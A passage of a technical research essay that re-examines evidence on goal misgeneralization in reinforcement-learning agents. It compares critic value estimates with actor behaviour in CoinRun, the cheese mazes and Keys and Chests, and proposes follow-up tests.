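The correct forecast for a similar view without a coin depends on the level. On a separated level, the coin might be further ahead, or the agent might have already missed it and left it behind. If these are about equally likely, the correct forecast is around 3. On an ordinary level, the coin is certainly ahead, and an agent with a 90% chance of reaching it in 75 steps has a value of about 8.3. Seeing a coin should therefore raise a correct forecast by about 3 points on a separated level and lower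 it by more than 2 on an ordinary one. The team didn't specify which kind of level the images without coins came from. A flat response lies between these two changes, so the bars for the beginning and middle of the level can't show that the critic made a mistake.

The correct value is clearer at the end wall. It is close to 10 when the coin is beside the wall, because the agent is about to touch it. If the coin is somewhere else, the agent stays near the wall and collects nothing. Randomly selected recordings on the page *coinrun videos*, which accompanies the replication by Shah and colleagues, show the agent going to the end of the level and the episode eventually timing out with zero reward. Even if the agent had a one in ten chance of going back for the coin, the correct value would be below 1.

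A correct estimate should therefore fall by nearly the coin's full value when the coin is missing from the end of the level, but the critic's average estimate did not measurably change. If that estimate was about right with the coin present, it was almost 10 points too high without it, which is about the largest error possible in this game.

When the agent was at the end wall and the coin was elsewhere, the critic predicted reward that the actor then failed to collect. Nothing in training discouraged this, because every end wall had a coin beside it.

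### Why the estimates rise towards the end

The difference in value between the beginning and end of the level is much weaker evidence, since a good critic would also give higher values near the end of ordinary levels. The strength of this evidence depends on how much higher those values would be.

Discounting explains little of a large gap in value estimates, because it takes only about 1.4 points off the 10-point value of a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 150 steps. The risk of failure could explain more. Some images from the beginning of a level come from runs that will end in death or at the 1,000-step limit that Cobbe and colleagues set in the original game, and most of those runs never produce an image from the end of the level.

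But a well-trained agent doesn't fail often. The agent Hilton and colleagues studied failed in fewer than 1 in 100 levels, though it had ten times as much training as this one. If the agent here reached the coin in 90% of ordinary levels and took 150 steps to do so, the correct value at the start would be about 7.7. A gap of more than about 2.3 points would then need another explanation.

One possibility is that the critic's estimates were too low at the start of the level. With the coin 150 steps away, the critic learns these estimates mainly from its own estimates for the steps in between. The agent also kept improving during training, so the estimates at the start may have lagged behind its skill. Estimates beside the coin would have become accurate much sooner, because the reward there arrives almost immediately.

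Running the agent on ordinary levels and comparing its value estimates with the rewards it then collects would show whether the estimates early in a level are too low. If they are, part of the gap between early and late estimates would not come from a preference for the end of the level. That error would still not explain the high value at a wall without a coin.

### Were the images the same apart from the coin?

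The team varied the stage and the presence of a coin, but did not describe how they produced the images. They might have drawn each frame twice, once with a coin and once without, or collected frames during play and sorted them by whether a coin was in view. The second method is easier, but the two groups of frames could then differ in ways other than the coin.

Differences in the character's position could distort the comparison at the end of the level. Touching the coin ends the episode, so during ordinary play the character can't stand against the wall with the coin still beside it. Without the coin, it can stand there for hundreds of steps. If the team sorted frames from play, the images without a coin may show the character closer to the wall on average. If the critic added 2 points for the coin and 2 points for being right up against the wall, the average value estimates with and without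 the coin could be equal, and the coin would appear to have no effect.

In the middle of a level, the bias probably goes the other way. The character must be able to reach the coin, so images with a coin may contain slightly more safe ground and fewer saws. This would make the coin look more valuable than it was, but no such effect appeared.

These problems affect the claim that the coin makes no difference more than they affect the claim that the critic overvalues the end of the level. Even if the images without a coin showed the character closer to the wall, the correct forecast for them would be about 0, so the critic's high estimates would still be wrong.

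### How small an effect the chart could show

A real effect of the coin could also have been too small to detect. Suppose there are 100 images with a coin and 100 different images without one, and the value estimates in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

√(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±0.28.

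Now suppose the same 100 frames appear with and without the coin. A frame that has a high value with the coin will usually have a high value without it, because the platforms and saws are the same. If the correlation between the two values is 0.9, the differences within pairs have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The standard error is then √(0.2/100), or about 0.045, and the interval shrinks to about ±0.09. Getting the same precision without pairs would take 1,000 separate images in each group.

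For comparison, a false coin in Hilton and colleagues' study raised a different critic's estimate by 3 percentage points. Whether the chart could show an effect of that size depends on how much the estimates vary between images. The team did not report this variation, but it could easily be about 10 points, since a false buzzsaw moved the estimate of Hilton and colleagues' critic by 9. The table gives the 95% interval on the coin's effect, in percentage points of the coin's reward.

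| Standard deviation of the estimates | 100 separate images in each group | 100 frames, each with and without the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | ±1.4 | ±0.4 |
| 10 points | ±2.8 | ±0.9 |
| 20 points | ±5.5 | ±1.8 |

With separate images, a true effect of 3 points would give a significant result only slightly more than half the time if the standard deviation were 10 points, and less than one time in five if it were 20. A comparison of paired frames would detect the effect more than nine times in ten, even with a standard deviation of 20.

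It is also unclear whether 950 is the total number of images or the number behind each bar. A total of 950 doesn't divide equally among eight bars, so either the groups differed in size or each bar represents 950 images. If 950 is the total, each bar represents about 119 images on average, and a standard deviation of 10 points gives an interval of about ±2.5 for separate images. If each bar represents 950, the interval is about ±0.9, and an effect of 3 points would have been obvious.

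A critic that tracked the coin should raise its estimate by much more than 3 points when the coin is visible. Suppose its usual mid-level estimate is 80%. If it treated a coin 20 steps away as certain reward, its estimate should rise to about 98%. Any of the designs in the table would detect an 18-point rise. The chart is therefore good evidence against a strong response to the coin, but only weak evidence against a slight one. A slight response wouldn't be very surprising, since the actor shares its trunk with the critic and may also be slightly drawn to the coin.

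The chart also shows a separate interval for each average, but the question is about the difference between the averages. Two intervals of equal width overlap until the averages are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but if the images were unpaired, the difference is already significant at about 2.8. If they were paired, the separate intervals are even less helpful because they include the variation between scenes that pairing removes. The team called the coin's effect insignificant without specifying a test. An interval for the difference at each stage would have been more informative.

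If many images came from the same few levels, the intervals would be too narrow, because images from the same level resemble each other and an ordinary bootstrap treats them as independent. This matters less for the main finding, because a large difference between stages would probably remain even with somewhat wider intervals.

An average can also hide effects that cancel. The features that the team found in 2021 combined coins with buzzsaws or with coloured ground, so a coin might raise the critic's value estimate in some surroundings and lower it in others. Comparing the estimates within each pair of frames would show whether the changes were all close to zero or scattered on both sides of it.

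Reward normalization makes it hard to read percentage points off the chart, because the critic's outputs are on the training run's own scale. But the bar for the end of the level with a coin gives a rough conversion. An agent beside the coin nearly always collects it, so that bar should be close to 100% of the coin's reward, and an effect of 3 percentage points should be about 3% of the bar's length.

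### What the gradient maps add

The bar chart shows that value is high at the end of the level, but not which part of the image is responsible. The end wall is the obvious candidate, but the end of a level could also look different in other ways, such as having fewer platforms ahead. The team used gradient maps to look for the cause.

Langosco and colleagues averaged each pixel's gradient over the three colour channels before scaling the map, and also blurred it. In the finished maps, the wall stands out "at least as much as the coin".

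The team warned against reading much into whether an attribution was positive or negative. Buzzsaws sometimes had positive attribution, which would seem to mean that the critic assigned them positive value. The team noted that Hilton and colleagues had run into the same difficulty, and it looked only at the size of the attribution.

The sign of a plain gradient can easily be confusing, because the gradient measures the effect of brightening a pixel rather than the effect of the object being there. Suppose a buzzsaw lowers the critic's value estimate, but brightening its pixels makes it look less like a buzzsaw. Brightening them then raises the estimate, so the buzzsaw has positive attribution.

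Ignoring the sign only partly solves the problem, because averaging over the colour channels has already removed some of the information. A yellow coin is strong in red and green and weak in blue. A network that detects yellow might have slopes of +1 for red, +1 for green and −2 for blue, which average to zero. The map would then be blank at the coin, even though the critic was responding to its colour. This is an extreme example, but partial cancellation is quite likely for a brightly coloured object and less likely for a grey or brown wall.

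The blur probably favours the wall too. Its width and standard deviation were both 5 pixels, so it is almost a plain average over a 5-by-5-pixel square. An isolated one-pixel spot keeps about 4% of its strength, while a vertical line one pixel wide keeps about 20%. The coin is larger than one pixel but still small in an image 64 pixels wide, so it loses more strength than a tall wall. In training images, where the coin is right next to the wall, the blur also mixes the two.

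The maps are therefore better evidence that the wall matters than that the coin doesn't, and the team drew no stronger conclusion from them. The wall also had large attribution in test images, where the coin was usually somewhere else and so could not have added to the wall's attribution.

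## The test with a wall the agent could pass through

On most separated levels, an agent that always moves right behaves the same as one that heads for the end wall. Armstrong and colleagues' agent, which jumped against the wall with the coin behind it, could have been doing either. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by letting the character walk through the end wall and keep going.

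The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. An agent that did this only 97% of the time would have about a 3% chance of doing it all 114 times, so the behaviour is very regular.

The team also plotted the critic's value estimate for one episode they considered typical. The estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. It did not reach that level again before the plot ended at about step 120.

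It is less clear how often the critic's estimate peaked at the wall. The team writes in the plot's caption that "this phenomenon" occurred every time, which might include the peak, but the 114 cases in the main text are only of the agent passing through the wall. The bar chart of average estimates helps a little, because it has a stage for images from beyond the wall. In the later revision of the preprint, Langosco and colleagues describe the estimate as much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, so the drop beyond the wall is probably not limited to one episode.

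### From one proxy to two

Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned to "move right" and the critic had learned to favour "move to the wall". In 2021, most of the same researchers had only one value trace and thought that the actor and critic both favoured the same proxy, the end of the level. That trace could not have shown a difference, because an agent can't go further right than a solid wall. The 2022 paper's list of failure types includes CoinRun twice, as a directional proxy for the actor and as a location proxy for the critic only.

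The critic gives its highest estimate when the character is touching the wall. An actor that had generalised consistently with this critic would stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through. The agent did neither, so the team concluded that the actor must have learned a different proxy from the critic. They added that the two must have different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others.

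The agent's behaviour is not in doubt. The weak step is the claim about what a consistent actor would do.

### Would a consistent actor stop at the wall?

The actor does not use the critic's value estimates to choose actions, so its actions are consistent with those estimates only as far as training has made them so.

A high value estimate also doesn't mean that a state is a good place to stay. When the character is right beside the coin on a training level, the correct estimate is about 10 because the agent's next move will take it into the coin. No state on the level has a higher value, but the agent's best move is to leave it, since it would collect nothing by staying.

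In training, the agent collected the coin by moving right at the wall, so the critic's high estimate was consistent with the actor's preference for moving right. When the coin is missing, the critic still predicts the reward and the actor still makes the move that used to lead to it. This could equally be described as a shared mistake or a disagreement.

The actor may not have behaved differently when it went through the wall. Pressing right keeps the character against a solid wall but takes it through a permeable one. Langosco and colleagues don't mention any change in the wall's appearance. If it looked the same, the actor received the same image and would have given the same action probabilities. An actor that had learned to reach the wall by pressing right would therefore have gone through too, at least the first time.

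The agent's 114 passes through the wall are therefore weak evidence against the claim that the actor heads for the wall. The agent kept going afterwards, which is better evidence, but this depends on how the network responds to images from a part of the game the agent had never visited.

### Images from beyond the wall

Every training level ended at the wall, so images from the other side were new to both the actor and the critic. The critic's lower estimates there could mean that it had learned to favour the wall, or they could be unreliable extrapolations. Averaging over many images doesn't settle this, because all the images from beyond the wall may be unfamiliar in the same way.

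Once the character is through, it has a tall wall behind it and open space ahead, which may also resemble the start of a level. At the start of a level, the critic's estimate is lower than at the end, and moving right is correct. If the network treats the two scenes alike, that would explain both the drop in value and the continued movement to the right, without requiring a difference in goals.

The agent's failure to return to the wall is also less informative because the agent has no memory. Once the wall has scrolled out of view, nothing in the frame indicates that it exists, so even an actor that headed for every wall it could see would keep going. Only the frames just after the agent passes through the wall, while it is still visible on the left, can show whether the wall attracts the actor.

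Even those frames don't test every version of the wall hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues gave the example of an agent that navigates towards a tall, left-facing wall as another possible explanation for the behaviour. From beyond the wall, the agent sees the side that faces right, so having learned to approach only left-facing walls would not make the actor turn around.

It is also possible that the actor is simply bad at going left. The coin was always to the right in training, so the agent probably had little practice at running back. The experiment has no control to show whether the agent could return to a wall behind it if it had learned to.

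"Move right" is still the simplest description of the actor's behavior, and it fits the results with both the solid and the permeable wall. But it may describe a habit more than a goal. Moving right is a good choice in almost any CoinRun frame, so an actor that responded to unfamiliar images with its most common action would also have passed through the wall 114 times.

### Why the two outputs would use different features

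The actor and critic have different tasks, which alone could make them rely on different parts of the image. An actor can do well by pressing right nearly all the time, as long as it jumps at the correct moments. It needs to detect saws, enemies and chasms, but not its distance from the end. The correct value changes along the level, so a critic that gave the same estimate nearly all the time would make large errors. The critic has to detect signs of progress, and the end wall is an excellent one.

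So the critic could depend on the wall while the actor ignored it, even if both had learned as much as training required. The more direct cause of this difference is that the actor is trained to choose an action and the critic to predict a number, though Langosco and colleagues may count it as a difference in inductive bias. It does not show that the network contains two separate goals.

The team described the actor's objective as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". By their account, the wall is a proxy for the coin, and moving right is a proxy for the wall. This is plausible, because far from the coin the actor learns mainly from changes in the critic's estimates. But the actor may have learned to move right from the coin's reward before the critic had learned anything about walls. To find out, one could save copies of the network throughout training and test each with the permeable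 wall.

### What the fall in value would do in training

The critic's lower estimate beyond the wall would affect the actor if training continued there. Suppose the estimate is 9 when the character is at the wall and 6 just after it has passed through, in the game's own points. (These numbers are invented, since the critic's outputs are on a different scale.) The step earns no reward, so the one-step error is

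δ = 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9 ≈ −3.0

If the character had stayed at the wall, the error would have been 0.999 × 9 − 9, or about −0.01, so passing through looks much worse than staying.

PPO adds the later errors to get the advantage. If the estimate stays at 6 for a long time after the passage, each later error is only −0.006, and together they bring the advantage to about −3.1. The advantage of staying at the wall indefinitely is about −0.2. PPO would therefore lower the probability of pressing right at the wall, and after enough updates the actor might well stop there, as Langosco and colleagues expected a consistent actor to do.

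The effect might not last, because the critic would be learning too. In the usual implementation, the target for each estimate is the old estimate plus the advantage. For the state at the wall, this is 9 − 3.1, or about 5.9. Without a coin the agent gets no reward, so the estimates on both sides of the wall would keep falling towards zero. Once they were equal, training would no longer push the actor towards either side.

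None of this happens in the experiment, because the agent no longer learns at test time. It didn't happen in the original training either, because the wall was solid then and the agent could never pass through it. The actor therefore never received a signal from the critic against passing through the wall.

### If the critic were right

Langosco and colleagues also made the broader claim that differences like this could cause the agent to pursue the wrong objective even if the critic had learned the true value function.

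In the conference version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues asked whether the actor was robustly optimising a critic that fails on new levels, or whether the critic was robust and the actor failed. They concluded that both fail. The critic gives a high estimate at a wall with no coin, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a correct critic.

The claim is still logically true, since even a perfect critic doesn't influence a trained agent's moves. But the cause of the failure would be how the actor responds to new images, not the disagreement between the two outputs.

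If "true" value means on-policy value, which PPO trains the critic to predict, it is zero once the agent has run past the coin for good. In the permeable-wall test, a perfect critic's estimate would therefore stay at zero as the character approached the wall, went through it and carried on. The critic would be correctly predicting failure, not disagreeing with the actor.

PPO doesn't train critics to predict what the best possible player could collect. A critic that did predict this would conflict with the actor, because that player could go back for the coin.

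A correct on-policy critic could help the actor if training continued on separated levels. At the 59% collection rate from Armstrong and colleagues' test, the critic would forecast 5.9, ignoring discounting. Collecting the coin would then give an error of +4.1, and missing it for good would give −5.9. These errors average to zero, as they should when the forecast is correct, but PPO would still make the actions that led to the coin more likely and those that missed it less likely. The actor would gradually learn to go for the coin, which fits the large improvement the team saw after moving the coin in just 2% of training levels.

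It would be troubling if a critic gave correct estimates on separated levels without any training on them while the actor failed on those levels. This could happen if the shared trunk detected the coin but only the critic used that information. These CoinRun results provide no example of it.

Langosco and colleagues called the mismatch at the permeable wall another example of goal misgeneralization. But their definition requires low reward on the test levels, and this mismatch doesn't reduce the reward. With the coin somewhere else, an agent that stayed at the wall, to which the critic supposedly assigned a higher value, would get the same reward as one that went through.

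### Tests that could separate the readings

The most direct follow-up would be to start the agent beyond the wall, standing still, with the wall visible to its left. In the published experiment, the agent always arrived from the left, and its speed may have carried it onwards. Starting it at various distances from the wall would also show whether the critic's estimate changes regularly or erratically with distance.

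The images would still be unlike those in training, though. Putting a permeable copy of the end wall in the middle of an ordinary level would avoid this, because the ground behind the copy would be like the ground in the training levels. If the value estimate then dropped after the character passed through, the drop would be much harder to dismiss as an unreliable extrapolation.

A third test would check the claim that an agent following the critic would stay at the wall. At each step, a program could try every action in a copy of the game and choose the one with the highest reward plus discounted value estimate. Looking several steps ahead would be better than looking one, because the estimates for neighbouring frames differ so little that small errors could decide the choice.

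| Test | Result that supports two different proxies | Result that counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Start the agent beyond the wall | The agent moves right, and the estimate is higher the closer the character is to the wall | The agent goes back to the wall, or the estimates follow no pattern |
| Put a permeable copy of the wall in mid-level | The estimate peaks at the copy and falls behind it, while the agent carries on | The estimate doesn't respond to the copy |
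| Choose actions using the critic's estimates | The character stays at the end wall | The character goes through the wall and doesn't return |

To find out whether the actor can learn to go to a wall, one could train a separate agent on levels where the coin lies beside a wall on the left or the right. If that agent turns back after passing through a permeable wall, the network can learn to do so, and the original agent's failure to turn back becomes stronger evidence that its actor ignores walls.

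The claim about inductive biases needs a different test. One could train the actor further on levels with a permeable wall, keeping the critic and the shared trunk fixed so that the value estimates don't change. If the actor soon learned to stop at the wall, the original mismatch would reflect a lack of experience with permeable walls. If it kept going through despite many negative advantages, it would be more plausible that the actor and critic differ in what they can easily learn.

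Researchers could also look for a value estimate inside the actor. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* describes an attempt to do this with probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. The researchers trained probes on the policy and value networks of PPO agents, but they didn't inspect the agents that had shared convolutional layers or measure the probes' accuracy against the true discounted reward.

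In the CoinRun agent, a probe on the shared trunk would be weak evidence that the actor uses the critic's information, because the trunk contains that information either way. The probe would have to be on layers that only the actor uses, if there are any between the trunk and the action probabilities. Even if a probe on those layers found a peak at the wall, researchers would still have to change the activations and see whether the agent moved differently.

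## Value and action in the cheese mazes

A critic's value estimates should be easier to interpret in a maze than in CoinRun. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. There are no saws or enemies. Every frame shows the whole maze, so the network loses little by having no memory. The mazes also have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares.

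Langosco and colleagues trained one agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained agents on mazes where the cheese appeared at random within a square region at the top right. The regions ranged from 1 to 16 squares across, in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when tested with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy unless their training region was quite large. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins had been enough for a large improvement, but those coins could appear anywhere in the level, while the cheese stayed within its region during training.

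The team published no value estimates for any of the maze agents. Their bar chart, gradient maps and permeable-wall test all come from CoinRun. They list the corner maze as an example of a location proxy, but that describes where the mouse goes, and the critic could have learned something else.

### Choices at decision squares

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent trained with a 5-by-5 region. They were interested in decision squares, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. In a maze without a decision square, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for.

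The team ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

The mouse has to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese, so this is better evidence of cheese-seeking than the collection rate in CoinRun was of coin-seeking. During training, the agent also had to find the cheese within its region. Agents trained with regions of one or two squares hardly had to search, and they did not pursue cheese outside the top-right corner area.

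Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the layout of each maze whether the agent would reach the cheese. Three distances were enough to predict this correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

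The agent was more likely to get the cheese when any of these three factors was small. Dropping the first reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others reduced it by less than one percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese did not reduce accuracy, so the evidence for that factor is weak.

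The effect of steps could partly be an artefact, since a longer path gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong turn. But when the team lengthened the path by hand in some mazes while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the actor became less likely to take even the first step towards the cheese.

Discounting can't explain choices like these. Ten extra steps lower the value of the cheese by about 1%, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner shouldn't affect that value at all. The agent's behaviour fits two competing tendencies, one towards the cheese and one towards the top right, whose relative strength depends on the maze. This is still a simplification, because in some mazes the agent settles well short of the corner without finding the cheese.

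The critic would be consistent with this actor only if its highest estimate at a decision square lay towards the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found eleven channels whose high activations moved with it.

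To test whether these channels carried the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and ran the rest of the network. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the actor mostly through the cheese's location, though the 11% shows that they also carry other information.

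The difference was smaller when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. Replacing the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with cheese in a random place and 0.88% with cheese in the same place. This average may understate the effect, because the agent has no real choice of direction at most squares.

Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value could also redirect the mouse. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but it was hard to steer to some places. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

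Such dedicated channels may not be typical. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which builds on this work, found no channels specialised for particular targets in an agent with several goals.

The eleven channels lie in the shared trunk, so the critic also has access to their information and could respond to cheese outside the training region. This result is clearer than the one in CoinRun, where Koch and colleagues found no feature that detected a moved coin regardless of its surroundings. But the maze team measured every edit by its effect on the mouse's actions, so the results don't show whether the critic does respond.

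In another experiment, the team recorded activations for the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted the difference while the mouse moved. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Each pair of runs could also have produced two value estimates, showing how much the cheese changed the critic's estimate, but the team did not report any.

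### A proposed test of agreement

Before publishing their results, three members of the team invited readers to predict them. One set of questions was about how often the actor's most probable action leads to the neighbouring square with the critic's highest value estimate. For example, if the mouse can go left to a square with a value of 5 or right to one with a value of 10, the actor and critic agree if the actor is most likely to go right.

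They asked this about decision squares in test mazes, about all squares in test mazes, and about squares in the top-right 5-by-5 region of training mazes. Two readers who answered in public gave very different forecasts:

| Squares | Chance of at least 75% agreement, first and second forecaster | Chance of at least 95% agreement, first and second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Decision squares in test mazes | 20% and 85% | 15% and 65% |
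| All squares in test mazes | 40% and 80% | 30% and 45% |
| Top-right region in training mazes | 60% and 90% | 45% and 80% |

The first forecaster gave a 40% chance that agreement between the critic and the actor at decision squares would reach 25%. A typical decision square has three exits, so picking one at random would match the actor about a third of the time. The forecaster therefore thought it more likely than not that the critic would systematically favour a different path from the actor.

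These are guesses made before any results were out, and there seems to be no published measurement to check them against. Neither the paper nor the team's follow-up analysis of the agent's choices reports a figure for how often the two outputs agree. The team wrote later in 2023 that it was looking forward to releasing work on this. Its code is public and the test needs no new training, so measuring the agreement would take fairly little work.

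Anyone running the test would have to distinguish the network's outputs from the mouse's moves. The network has 15 outputs, as in CoinRun, but the mouse can only move in four directions or stay still. Three outputs move it left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the other seven do nothing. If up has a probability of 0.4 and the three outputs for left have 0.2 each, up is the most likely single output, but the mouse is more likely to go left, with a total probability of 0.6.

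The average over all squares would also be less informative than it sounds. In a maze without loops, the first step towards the cheese differs from the first step towards the corner only on the path between them. On every other square, a critic that tracks the cheese would favour the same step as one that tracks the corner, so high agreement there could simply mean that both outputs had learned to get around a maze.

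### A difference of 0.02 points

Even at a decision square, the difference in value between the exits can be tiny. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps away and the mouse is certain to go straight to it from wherever it is. The neighbouring square on the cheese side is 9 steps from the cheese, and the one on the corner side is 11 steps from it. With the agents' discount factor of 0.999, a perfect critic would give them values of

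10 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 9.91 and 10 × 0.999¹¹ ≈ 9.89.

The square the mouse has just come from is also 11 steps away, so it gets 9.89 too. A wrong turn adds only two steps, because the mouse would immediately turn back.

A real critic could easily get the order of 9.91 and 9.89 wrong. Some of its error will be the same for both squares, since the two images are nearly identical, and this part cancels. Suppose the error that remains in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 points and is zero on average. The critic would then rank the cheese side above the corner side only about 65% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, it would do so 54% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. (Reward normalization changes the scale of the real outputs, but it shrinks or stretches the gap and the error together.)

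Training would have done little to reduce an error of 0.01 points in the critic's value estimate, because the error would add only 0.0001 to the squared-error loss. Training also put little pressure on the critic to track where the cheese was in the 5-by-5 region. If the cheese's position changed the length of the path by 8 steps, a critic that ignored it would be wrong by about 0.08 points. Training put much more pressure on the actor to track the cheese, because a mouse that went to the wrong part of the region and stayed there would get no reward.

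Disagreement between the policy and the critic at a decision square could just mean that the critic is slightly imprecise. The training mazes are a control for this, because the agent nearly always reaches the cheese in them. Its most probable action there should usually be right, so low agreement would suggest that the critic can't reliably rank neighbouring squares.

Comparing squares that are further apart would also help. Five steps into each branch, the mouse would be 5 steps from the cheese on one side and 15 on the other, with values of about 9.95 and 9.85. This gap is five times as large, so with an error of 0.05 points in the difference, the critic would get the order right about 98% of the time.

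The gap of 0.02 points assumes that the mouse always turns back after a wrong turn, which this agent doesn't do. The critic's target is the on-policy value, which reflects the agent's own failures. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese 95% of the time from the square on the cheese side, but only 10% of the time from the square on the corner side, because it usually continues to the corner and stays there. The correct values are then about 9.4 and 1.0, a gap of more than 8 points.

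But the critic had little opportunity to learn about this larger gap. By the end of training, the agent reached the cheese in practically every episode, so a wrong turn almost never meant losing the reward. In a test maze, the critic could well give both squares a value near 10, which would be about right for the first and far too high for the second.

Both the size and the direction of the gap therefore matter. If the critic's estimate were several points higher on the corner side, ordinary imprecision would be unlikely to explain the gap, and the critic would have learned a location proxy like the one in CoinRun.

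### What an agreement rate would mean

The mouse is more likely to reach the cheese from the cheese side of a decision square, so a correct critic would give that side a higher value even in mazes where the actor heads for the corner. If the actor's most probable action is towards the cheese in about 71% of mazes, as the collection rate suggests, a correct critic would agree with the actor about 71% of the time.

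| Exit with the critic's highest estimate | Approximate agreement at decision squares |
|---|---|
| Always the one towards the cheese | 71% |
| Always the one towards the corner | 29% at most |
| The same one the actor favours | 100% |
| Any of three exits, at random | 33% |

These figures are rough, because the mouse samples its actions from the actor's probabilities and can leave the path later. But they show that high agreement isn't necessarily good, since a critic that agreed with the actor 100% of the time would be making the same mistakes. An agreement rate of about 30% could come from a critic that tracks the corner or from one whose rankings are mostly noise.

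It would be more useful to record which exit the critic gives the higher value, separately for mazes where the actor goes towards the cheese and mazes where it goes towards the corner. If the critic's estimate were clearly higher on the cheese side while the actor turned towards the corner, the critic would have learned something about the cheese that the actor's behaviour did not show. The region-trained maze agent seems better suited to this test than CoinRun, because its trunk does track cheese outside the training region.

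### Cheese in the late layers

A later study used probes to look for information about the cheese throughout the same network. Its mazes had no walls, and the mouse and the cheese could be anywhere. Probes could detect whether a maze contained cheese from the activations of almost any layer, and in most layers their accuracy was 100%. From about the fourth residual layer onwards, a single activation seemed to be enough.

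This is not very surprising, since the cheese is a yellow patch in an otherwise nearly empty picture. But it shows that the actor's tendency to ignore distant cheese isn't due to the network failing to detect it.

The study then measured how much the activations in each layer changed when the cheese was removed. It kept the cheese in the bottom-left corner and moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal. Nearby cheese had the strongest effect in the late layers, especially the fully connected layer just before the value output. This matched the mouse's behaviour, which changed sharply near the cheese and hardly at all far from it.

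It would be easy to read this as evidence that the critic values nearby cheese. But the same fully connected layer also feeds the actor. If h is the list of activations in that layer, the value estimate and the score for an action a, from which the program calculates the action's probability, are

V = w · h + b and score(a) = uₐ · h + cₐ

where w and uₐ are lists of learned weights, and b and cₐ are constants. If adding the cheese changes the activations by d, the value estimate changes by w · d and the action's score by uₐ · d. The study measured the size of d, which doesn't determine either of these.

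In a layer with two activations, for example, nearby cheese might raise the first by 3 and leave the second alone, so d = (3, 0). If the actor's weights for the step towards the cheese are (1, 0) and the critic's weights are (0, 1), the score for that step rises by 3 and the value estimate doesn't change. If the weights were swapped, the same change in the shared layer would raise the value estimate by 3 and leave the score unchanged.

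A probe on this layer has the same problem, because it learns its own weights. It can find information that the critic's weights ignore.

The value output would answer the question much more directly. The difference between the network's value estimates for the same maze with and without cheese is w · d. The mazes should have walls, as the training mazes did. In the empty mazes, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only near the edges and corners and had no consistent direction in the middle, so the critic's estimates there might be just as unreliable.

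## Keys, chests and coloured objects

Langosco and colleagues also tested agents in two other kinds of environment, one with keys and chests and one with coloured objects. There is good evidence about what the actor does in both, but almost none about the critic.

### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze that contains both. Walking over a key adds it to an inventory shown in the top right of the image. If the agent has a key, walking over a chest opens it and uses up one key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

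Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, so that half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it also tried to collect the keys shown in the inventory, and spent the rest of the episode doing this while chests remained unopened.

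The agent's average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Detours for spare keys can't explain much of the drop, because a 50-step detour lowers the discounted value of the last chest by only about 5%. Unless the test levels also had fewer chests that could be opened, most of the loss probably came from chests the agent never reached.

The team suggested that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys are a less sparse goal than chests. This is only partly convincing. Every opened chest uses up a key, so a competent agent collects hardly more keys in training than it opens chests. But the agent needs a key before it can open a chest, and training levels have many chests and few keys, so most of the work is finding the next key.

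As with the cheese mazes, the team published no value estimates for this agent.

### When a key should raise the value estimate

A correct critic forecasts the reward from all the chests the agent will go on to open. Picking up a key earns no reward, but the forecast should still rise, because the agent might otherwise have failed to find that key. The rise is small for an agent that nearly always finds its keys and larger for one that often gets lost. This rise can teach the actor to fetch keys even when it won't reach a chest until much later.

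Suppose each chest is worth 1 point and there is no discounting. The agent opens a chest 80% of the time if it still has to find the key, and 95% of the time if it already has one. In a training level with two keys and four chests, the correct forecast is 1.60 at the start, 1.75 after the first key and 1.90 after the second.

A critic could get all three numbers right by counting keys, assigning 0.80 points to each key in the maze and 0.95 to each key in the inventory. It wouldn't need any information about the chests, because there are always more than enough of them in training.

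In a test level with four keys and two chests, the same agent might pick up all the keys before opening either chest.

| Keys in the inventory | Keys left in the maze | Correct forecast | Critic that counts keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
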